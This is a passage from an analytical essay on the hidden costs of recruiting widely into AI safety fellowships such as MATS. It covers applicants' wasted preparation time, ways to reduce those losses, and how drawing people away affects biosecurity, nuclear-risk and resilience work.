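Here, *C*′(μ) is the cost of a little more preparation, and *g*(0) measures how much that preparation raises the chance of winning. When luck varies more, *g*(0) is smaller, so the gap between the prizes must be larger to produce the same effort. Both workers prepare equally hard, so luck alone decides who wins.

In the model, this is efficient if workers don't mind risk. Competing firms choose the prizes so that the value of extra effort equals its cost, and the two prizes add up to the value of what the workers produce. Nobody sets the prizes this way for AI safety fellowships, and rejected applicants get nothing. Their effort helps the field only if it makes them better at the work. Learning to run experiments probably does that, but rehearsing for a coding test mostly moves one applicant ahead of another. The applicant who kept the log got full marks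 on MATS's coding test but did not get an offer.

Lazear and Rosen also show that contestants won't sort themselves into suitable leagues when only they know their own ability, because weaker ones still prefer the contest with the best players and the biggest prizes. Organisers therefore need to use past performance or credentials to decide who may enter. When contestants don't know their own ability either, Lazear and Rosen suggest "tryouts" and minor leagues where they can find out without spending much time or money. Part-time programmes such as SPAR could serve this purpose.

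People may also enter because they overrate their chances. In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had small groups choose, over many rounds, whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The best-ranked entrants shared $50 and the rest lost $10 each, so the group as a whole lost money if more than five entrants ranked too low. The ranking was decided by chance in some rounds and by scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles in others. More people entered when skill mattered, and entry was highest in groups that had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that everyone else in their group had volunteered for the same reason.

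Something similar could happen to a student who is the best programmer in a class and then applies to a fellowship full of people who were the best in theirs. But later experiments by Don Moore and colleagues found too many entrants in easy contests and too few in hard ones. People tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. AI safety research is hard, so a recruitment campaign could attract some people who overrate themselves while others who would do well stay away. No study has tested which mistake is more common in AI safety.

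### Who bears the losses

A venture investor can back 50 start-ups and expect most to fail, because the investor bears the losses and one success can cover them. A charitable funder looking for rare successes also pays for the fellowships that fail, but it doesn't compensate rejected applicants for their time or unplaced fellows for what they give up. A programme that doubles its applicants may pay only a little more for screening, while on the main estimate the additional applicants would together spend thousands of hours. Programmes therefore have reason to recruit more widely than they would if they bore these losses themselves.

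Entrants are also less able than funders to bear the risk. As Lazear and Rosen point out, a firm can spread its risk over many workers, but each worker has only one career. A funder that supports 126 fellows can be fairly confident that some will succeed, but a fellow who fails gets no share of the others' success, apart from the lower risk from AI that benefits everyone.

The usual reply is that entrants are adults who chose to try. That is a good answer for someone who knows the odds and applies in their spare time, but a weaker one for someone who leaves a job because recruiters said the field was short of people. MATS describes AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained problems" and encourages people to apply even if they don't meet all its criteria. Both statements can be sincere, and some applicants who don't meet them all do get in. But the shortage is mainly of senior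 people, which a beginner could easily misunderstand.

Several programmes publish their acceptance rates, but someone deciding whether to spend a year preparing needs to know how often people with a similar background find lasting work, including those who never got into a fellowship. No programme publishes this, and probably none knows it. People also consent less freely when they feel that refusing would make them complicit in a catastrophe, or when their friends treat a stable job as a lack of commitment.

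A large enough public benefit could still justify some losses. Over ten years, an exceptional researcher who is worth five average ones and needs six months to become useful does 47.5 years of an average researcher's work. The rejected applicants' 16,400 hours come to about nine years, so finding one more such researcher per round would outweigh that loss several times over. It wouldn't make up for 110,000 hours of preparation, about 61 years of work, if that preparation were useless for anything else. Application time alone is therefore unlikely to defeat the argument for searching widely, but widespread full-time preparation could.

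Even when the total gain exceeds the loss, those who lose have a claim to some of the gain. If exceptional researchers are as valuable as the argument implies, funders can afford to compensate the people who lose. Paying $30 an hour for all 16,400 hours would cost about $490,000, roughly a quarter of the $1.9 million that 126 fellows receive in stipends. That doesn't make paying everyone who fills in a form a good policy, since it would attract frivolous applications.

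### Ways to reduce the losses

Publishing odds takes little effort and respects people's right to decide for themselves. An overall acceptance rate would help, but applicants would learn much more from the rate for people with similar experience and from the share of each cohort in paid safety work a year later. Published odds won't correct overconfidence on their own. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, most entrants expected the group to lose money but still expected to make some themselves. Low published odds may also discourage able people who already doubt themselves.

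Rejecting people earlier would save more time. MATS already turns most people down before asking for the longer answers, and in its winter 2027 round it again asks only those who advance to apply to mentors' groups. If it had also rejected the lowest-scoring 40% of the 804 people who reached the summer round's last stage before that stage began, it would have saved about 5,800 hours, but it would also have lost about a quarter of the people whom mentors ranked in the empirical track. Shortening the last stage looks better, because cutting it from 18 hours to five would save over 10,000 hours without turning anyone away sooner. The applicant with the log spent only three and a half hours on ERA's whole selection process, including two interviews, and got an offer.

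Rejection letters could tell people more. Another applicant gathered letters from more than 20 organisations and found that nearly all invited people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for anyone who has already taken its courses. Some letters were only a few sentences long, while ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, had seven versions for different kinds of applicant. MATS gave at least one person who reached the last stage long comments, mostly written with language models, on their work test.

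*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* argues that every programme should have at least two rejection letters with useful next steps, and that writing them takes relatively little effort. It mainly aims to keep rejected applicants from leaving the field. But some applicants would be better off leaving, or doing other useful work, and always encouraging them to try again can lead them to lose more time. Programmes should at least tell applicants whether they came close or had little chance. A few of those who came close will be exceptional people whom the programme overlooked, so telling them how close they came also helps the search for exceptional researchers.

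Sharing applications would spare people from repeating the same tasks. Constellation's Astra fellowship already accepts references and coding scores from MATS applications. But programmes might also start sharing verdicts, which, at a selection validity of 0.5, could cut an exceptional person's chance of getting into at least one of two programmes from as much as 62% to about 39%. It would be safer to share forms, references and test results and let each programme decide for itself.

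Paid trials shift some of the burden from applicants to whoever benefits from the information. If all 519 people who got a work test or interview had done three hours of paid work at $50 an hour, it would have cost about $78,000, or $620 per offer. Having to pay would also give mentors a reason to test only people they might take. Longer trials should be part time where possible. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that it is unreasonable to ask established people to leave a job for a three-month programme with no guarantee of stable work afterwards. A trial that let them keep their jobs would remove most of that risk, though people with children or long hours would still find it hard.

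Unplaced fellows need a different kind of help. *The case for EA endeavour career insurance* proposes protection for people who take on risky projects in effective altruism. A grant could include the option of a further "transition grant" if the project fails, and members of the community could promise references and help finding an ordinary job. It also calls for public recognition of people whose projects were worth the risk but failed.

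Supporting unplaced fellows might add only modestly to a fellowship's costs. If a fifth of 126 fellows found no safety work and each received $5,000 a month for three months, the support would cost about $380,000. That is $3,000 for each of the 126 fellows, or a fifth of the stipend. If half found no safety work, it would be $7,500 per fellow. BlueDot already gives career transition grants, but for moving into the field rather than leaving it.

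According to the proposal, people could abuse guaranteed grants. Some might search less hard for a job, and those who expected to fail would have the most reason to sign up. A fixed sum that fellows keep even if they find work the next day would largely avoid the first problem, and covering every fellow would avoid the second. Rejected applicants are harder to insure, because anyone can apply and nobody can check how much they gave up to apply.

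*Luc Brinkman's Shortform* suggests nearly the opposite. People would pledge to work on AI safety, and those who couldn't find a job in it would give 10% of their income to the movement, which they could reclaim if they returned. Brinkman called this a very early idea and wasn't convinced it was desirable. The pledge might make people try harder, but someone who spent a year failing to enter the field and then took an $80,000 job would also owe $8,000 a year. Insurance would instead move the loss from a failed attempt to the funders, who can spread it over many fellows and decide how many people to recruit.

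## What recruitment costs other catastrophic-risk fields

The rest of *L*, the total loss in the search argument, falls outside AI safety. Someone who spends a year trying to become a safety researcher might otherwise have worked on preventing pandemics, reducing nuclear risk or keeping people fed after a disaster. How much those fields lose depends mainly on how many entrants would have worked in them and whether they come back.

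### How to count the loss

Displacement is the share of entrants who would otherwise have done useful work in another catastrophic-risk field. The loss to those fields is

*N* × *d* × *T* × *v*,

where *N* is the number of entrants, *d* is displacement, *T* is the average number of years each displaced person loses, and *v* is the value of a year's work in the other field. If *v* is in years of a typical AI safety researcher's work, the loss is in the same units as the gain from finding an exceptional one.

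*T* probably varies the most, so the number of rejected applicants is a poor guide to the loss. If a biology student applies to MATS, gets rejected and returns to pandemic research a month later, that field loses a month of work. Another student might drop a doctorate in microbiology, retrain in machine learning, fail to find safety work and end up at a software company. If human researchers are still needed for ten years, biosecurity then loses ten years of work, as much as if 120 people each lost a month, and AI safety gains nothing.

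Recruiters are responsible only for people who would otherwise have stayed away from AI safety, and many people would have turned to AI without encouragement. A field that loses someone to AI safety loses only the difference between that person and their replacement. If 50 equally qualified people want one post and one of them leaves for AI safety, there is a 2% chance that the best candidate has left. Even then, if ability follows a bell curve, the runner-up is on average only 0.4 standard deviations worse.

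### A break-even example

Suppose a recruitment campaign attracts 1,000 entrants who would not otherwise have tried to join AI safety. The example makes these assumptions:

- 200 of them find lasting work in AI safety and 800 don't.
- 5% would otherwise have done useful work in another catastrophic-risk field, which finds nobody to replace them.
- Those who are displaced and unplaced lose one year and then return to the other field.
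- A year's work is worth the same in both fields, and the year spent trying to join AI safety produces nothing.
- The campaign finds one exceptional researcher whom the field would otherwise have missed, and who does as much as 50 typical researchers for ten years.

The other field loses 40 person-years (800 × 0.05 × 1 × 1) because of the unplaced entrants. The exceptional researcher does the equivalent of 500 years of typical work and makes up for the loss in less than ten months.

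It is plausible that recruitment would find one such person. Even if the new entrants were on average half a standard deviation weaker than the existing pool, 1,000 of them would include two or three people good enough for that pool's top 1%. But valuing an exceptional researcher at 50 typical researchers is far above the three to eight that evidence from other sciences supports. At a value of five, the gain is 50 years of work, which only just exceeds the loss.

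The table shows how high displacement would have to be for the loss from the 800 unplaced entrants to cancel the gain.

| Exceptional researcher is worth | One month lost | One year lost | Three years lost | Ten years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 typical researchers | Never | 63% | 21% | 6.3% |
| 8 | Never | 10% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 75% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 45% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

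If a year in the other field is worth twice as much as a year in AI safety, every percentage halves. If the campaign has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the exceptional researcher, every percentage falls to a tenth. A short horizon reduces the gain, but it also limits how much each displaced person can lose. If AI takes over the work after three years, a researcher worth 50 typical ones produces 150 years of work instead of 500. Break-even displacement then falls from 63% to 19% for people who lose one year. It stays at 6.3% for people who never return, because they lose three years instead of ten.

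Nobody has measured how many people AI safety draws away from other catastrophic-risk fields, but the size of those fields limits the number. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, an essay from the fellowship provider Pivotal, cites an estimate that about 160 people work full time on biological risks to human survival. If 5% of MATS's 2,203 summer applicants would otherwise have worked in biosecurity, that would be 110 people, or two thirds of that workforce. The field could hardly have employed so many at once, so 5% is probably too high. But even 1% would be 22 people, about a seventh of the workforce, so losing a small share of these applicants to AI safety could matter a great deal to biosecurity.

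A programme could estimate how many people it draws away from other catastrophic-risk fields by asking applicants what they would do if rejected, then contacting them a year later to see what they did.

The example also leaves out the 200 people who are placed. At 5% displacement, ten of them would have worked in another field. If those ten stay in AI safety for ten years, the other field loses 100 person-years, more than twice the loss from the 800 unplaced entrants. Their safety work fully offsets this loss if it is as valuable as the work they would have done otherwise. If it is less valuable, the programme could do more harm by placing these ten people than by recruiting the 800 it doesn't place.

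### When the other field loses an exceptional person

The estimate so far assumes that every displaced person is a typical worker. But if a few people produce most of the value in AI safety, the same is probably true in biosecurity. If each of the 40 displaced people had a 1% chance of being worth 50 typical colleagues, the expected loss rises from 40 person-years to about 60. If the chance was 5%, perhaps because able people change fields more easily, the expected loss rises to 138 person-years.

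The largest single loss to another field could be the exceptional researcher the search was meant to find. If someone would be worth 50 typical researchers in either AI safety or biosecurity, recruiting them into AI safety adds nothing overall unless AI safety work is more valuable than biosecurity work.

How often people who are exceptional at AI safety would also be exceptional in another catastrophic-risk field depends on how much the two fields reward the same abilities. If ability in AI safety correlates at 0.5 with ability in biosecurity, about one in eight people in the top 1% for AI safety would also be in the top 1% for biosecurity. At a correlation of 0.8, more than a third would be. The overlap is probably larger for people who found and run organisations than for those who study the inner workings of language models, because hiring, raising money and choosing projects are useful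 in any field.

Biosecurity would also have had to discover these people. If it would have rejected them or given them routine work, AI safety deserves some credit for finding them. The loss to biosecurity is therefore clearest for people who already have good records there, who are also the easiest for AI safety programmes to recognise.

### Cotra's case for moving generalists to biosecurity

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025) that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. By generalists she meant people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She considered AI the greater danger, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20–30% from AI and about 1–3% from biology. But she thought biosecurity had far fewer people and more straightforward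 work to do, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces.

She thought the move would suit people who find it hard to tell whether their AI work does any good. She thought it would also suit engineers, physical scientists, and people who like technical problems with clear feedback but are not cut out for machine-learning research.

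A rough calculation shows how one more worker could be worth about as much in biosecurity as in AI safety, even if the risk is a tenth as large. Suppose that doubling the number of people in either field would remove the same proportion of its risk. The value of one more worker is then proportional to the risk divided by the number already there. At the middle of Cotra's ranges, AI has 25 percentage points of risk and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 workers, and biology has 2 points and 160 workers, so one more worker would be worth between one and two times as much in AI safety as in biosecurity. At the ends of her ranges, the result varies from biosecurity being almost twice as valuable to AI safety being almost five times as valuable. If biosecurity work is also easier to do well, as Cotra thinks, it could be the better choice for many people.

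Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra was relying on an estimate by her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the funder's biosecurity work. She guessed that the estimate covered people who use AI to make biological weapons, but not an AI that uses such weapons to take power. Biological defences could help in the second case too, so she thought the comparison was somewhat biased in AI's favour. Snyder-Beattie also expects very advanced AI fairly soon, and his estimate already took that into account.

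Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe ignores other things at stake in AI, such as how good the future is if humanity survives, or whether a small group uses AI to seize power. Cotra accepted this as a strong reason to work on AI for people who care about those problems and are suited to them. But she said the great majority of generalists in AI work on takeover and ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biology is fair.

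David Thorstad challenged the 1–3% estimate. He said there was little evidence of existential risk from biology, and that people struggled to give him a plausible example. Snyder-Beattie offered mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. This answers the request for an example but doesn't show how likely the danger is. If the biological risk were a tenth of Cotra's estimate, then by the same calculation one more worker would be 10 to 20 times as valuable in AI safety as in biosecurity, and her case would hold only if biosecurity work were much easier.

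Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, seconded the advice, particularly for people who get things done. His support adds only a little, because he worked for the same funder and said he hadn't thought about the question a great deal either. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests that too many people have moved from other catastrophic risks into AI, partly because AI work carries more status and is better for a career. But it recommends only that the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people choose biosecurity. If the shortage is that small, AI safety can recruit thousands of people without harming biosecurity much, as long as it doesn't attract those few.

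### Whether biosecurity has room

Drawing someone away from another field does harm only if that field could have used them. The evidence on biosecurity seems contradictory at first, because organisers say they badly need people while newcomers say they can't get in.

*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by someone who supports student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that biosecurity's main constraint is a shortage of people. Pivotal's essay estimates that fewer than 30 people work specifically on layered defences such as protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection and rapid medicines. So a single cohort of 20 fellows could make a noticeable difference. Pivotal ran its first nine-week biodefence fellowship from August to October 2026 and accepted applications from people with no experience in biology.

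A young person who became interested in biosecurity in 2023 writes that introductory courses and short projects are easy to find, but that moving from them to a full-time job is much harder than newcomers expect. Advisers tell young people that they don't need another degree, while organisations hire former congressional staff, people with doctorates in microbiology and experienced engineers. The writer argues that if good jobs require five or ten years of preparation, the field should say so. The rules of one of the field's best-known fellowships, the Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, support the complaint. Applicants must have a master's or doctorate, be enrolled in a doctoral programme, or have at least three years of relevant work experience.

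80,000 Hours replied with a count of the biosecurity roles on its job board in 2025:

| Experience required | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level, or entry-level to junior | 44 | 15% |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 | 24% |
| Junior to mid-level | 31 | 11% |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 | 25% |
| Mid-level to senior, or senior (10 years or more) | 60 | 21% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |

About half of the 287 roles were open to people with less than five years' experience, but such people wouldn't necessarily be hired. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that if competition is strong, junior posts could go to people with much more experience than the advertisement requires. The original writer added that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or general expressions of interest, and that a young person without a doctorate could realistically compete for no more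 than five or ten of those listed at the time.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety roles listed on the same board over the three years to March 2026. These averaged about 1,200 a year, roughly four times the biosecurity total for 2025, but AI safety probably has six to twelve times as many specialists. Biosecurity therefore doesn't look unusually short of openings for its size, although its listings include jobs well outside the work that the 160 specialists do.

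Competition for technical jobs in biosecurity may be severe. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?* asks whether every technical role, junior or senior, has 50 or more qualified applicants. Nobody has confirmed this ratio. It comes from an engineering undergraduate's impression of LinkedIn listings, where every job they looked at had more than 300 applicants per place, and others repeat it as something they have heard. LinkedIn counts include people with no relevant skills, and the student had no way to judge who was qualified.

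These accounts are compatible if biosecurity lacks people to start and run projects but has plenty of candidates for ordinary posts. Mentors are scarce as well. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, whose author has launched almost three mentored research programmes, reports that the number of available mentors limits all of them, as it does in AI safety. Biosecurity would therefore lose little, at least for now, from the recruitment of most junior entrants into AI safety, but it would lose a lot if AI safety recruited a capable organiser who could have taken charge of a country's stockpile of respirators.

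Other fields also lose less when AI safety recruits students who still need long training. If an undergraduate would need seven years of study before doing useful biosecurity work, and AI may transform the field within five, biosecurity loses very little when that student spends a year on AI safety. It loses more when the recruit is about to finish a relevant doctorate.

### Nuclear risk and resilience

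No comparable count of openings by experience level seems to exist for nuclear risk or for resilience to the collapse of food supplies and infrastructure. The limited evidence suggests that charities in these fields lack the money to hire, while government agencies have vacancies for rather different people.

*Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) examines the US nuclear security workforce. In 2020 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, estimated that it would need 2,369 staff by 2026, but its budget request for that year covered only 2,003, a shortage of 15%. The wider workforce, however, is mostly guards, military personnel, and contractors at laboratories and plants. Few people considering an AI safety fellowship would otherwise have joined it. Computer security may be the main exception, because nuclear sites increasingly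 need specialists whom AI companies also want. The agency funded the study, which is some reason for caution about how it describes the shortage.

Nuclear policy groups are much closer to AI policy in the kind of people they employ, and they seem to have few openings. Manning (2026), a junior fellow, writes in *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* that disarmament and nonproliferation organisations are generally hiring little, and that many teams have only one or two people under 27. This is one person's impression, but it fits a snapshot of vacancies at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a leading think tank. 80,000 Hours listed two jobs there, and the only one in nuclear policy required at least five years' experience.

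Gross attributes the narrowing of nuclear careers to funders' growing interest in AI, pandemics and climate change (*The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*). Charitable funding for reducing nuclear risk is $40–50 million a year. It will probably fall further, because the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 30% of it, left the field in 2024. In 2025, Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving alone gave away three to four times the nuclear field's annual total, mostly to attract and train people for work on AI.

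ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed the world after a nuclear winter or a collapse of infrastructure, lost funding in a similar way. According to *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025), its main funder moved towards AI safety, and ALLFED needed $800,000 to avoid cutting half its budget. It has since had to shrink. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED and was asking for donations, but he agreed that AI safety should get more money in total. He argued only that an additional dollar for resilience would do about as much good as one for AI safety.

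An AI safety programme that attracted a would-be ALLFED researcher in 2025 probably took nothing from the resilience field, because ALLFED was struggling to pay the staff it had. The field lost much more from the shift in funding. At $100,000 a year per job, $800,000 pays for eight person-years, as much as the field would lose from 160 unplaced entrants in the break-even example. Recruitment didn't cause that shift, though both follow from the belief that AI is the most urgent risk. A funder who wants to protect other fields from the growth of AI safety may therefore do more by paying for jobs in them than by limiting the number of AI safety applicants.

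### People with established careers elsewhere

An experienced professional who moves into AI safety usually gives up more useful work than a student does. In the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter asked whether recruiters account for this loss. The commenter couldn't see why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless, or had worked in public health, should move to AI safety, and had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests.

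In reply, one person agreed that some people shouldn't switch, but pointed out that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters, policy researchers and communications staff, whose skills carry over from other fields. They added that very capable people often stay away because they doubt themselves, so discouraging messages can also do harm. Kairos, which runs the part-time programme SPAR, has tried to word its decision emails so that people who seem better suited to other work consider doing that work, while good candidates don't read too much into a rejection.

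Another reply mentioned two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Its writer called the situation an emergency for which many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing. The doctors' example shows that a switch can succeed, but not how many similar people tried and failed or what the two would have achieved in public health.

Suppose an epidemiologist does twice as much each year as a typical person in pandemic prevention. If they moved to AI safety, they would retrain for a year and then do as much as a typical researcher for nine years. Over those ten years, they would give up 20 typical person-years of pandemic prevention for 9 of AI safety, so the switch is worthwhile only if typical AI safety work is at least 2.2 times as valuable. Cotra's ranges are compatible with a ratio that high but don't establish it. If the epidemiologist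 instead ran an AI safety organisation, and did so twice as well as a typical manager from the first day, the switch would be worthwhile as long as the two kinds of work were equally valuable.

*Longtermists should work on AI* argues that AI is important enough that most people who give great weight to the long-term future should work on it rather than in other fields, though it accepts that a major career change can require very large sacrifices. It rejects the reply that uncertainty about priorities is a reason to spread people across many fields.

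In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board stopped advertising mid-level and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept junior ones. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explained that rapid progress in AI had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation". Biosecurity stayed on the board because AI could make biological attacks easier. The policy therefore probably protects biosecurity from losing recruits to AI better than it protects the other three fields. The junior listings still offer a way into those fields for people whose experience wouldn't yet help much with AI.

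### One pipeline for several fields

Recruitment can also supply other fields with people. In autumn 2026 MATS added a biosecurity track, open to people from engineering, epidemiology, machine learning, national security and several other backgrounds. According to MATS, applicants fill in one general form for the AI and biosecurity tracks and can choose more than one track. Someone who came to MATS because of AI can therefore discover that biosecurity suits them better without starting again elsewhere.

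Of the track's eight mentors' groups that MATS described for the autumn, about half mainly study what advanced AI adds to biological risk, for example by testing whether models help novices with laboratory work. Only one concentrates on physical defences such as protective equipment and shelters, the kind of work Cotra thought most needed people. An engineer interested in pandemics could therefore end up evaluating AI models instead of building air filters. MATS's *Research Fellow* (2026) shows that the track will continue in winter 2027, with projects including physical defences and resilient supply chains. The first cohort finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many of its fellows will stay in biosecurity.

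SPAR has also begun to offer projects on AI and biology, and BlueDot teaches a biosecurity course alongside its AI courses. ALLFED reports that four of its former volunteers moved into paid biosecurity jobs, so even a field with little money can train people for another field.

A few such moves could cancel the loss in the break-even example. If 1% of the 800 unplaced entrants went into biosecurity for ten years because of what they learned while trying to join AI safety, that field would gain 80 person-years, twice the 40 it lost. They would need to find jobs there, which engineers and organisers are more likely to do than recent graduates. An AI safety programme that turns down a good engineer could, with permission, pass the application to a biodefence fellowship. This would take very little effort, and one referral that led to ten years of useful work would make up for a quarter of the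 loss.
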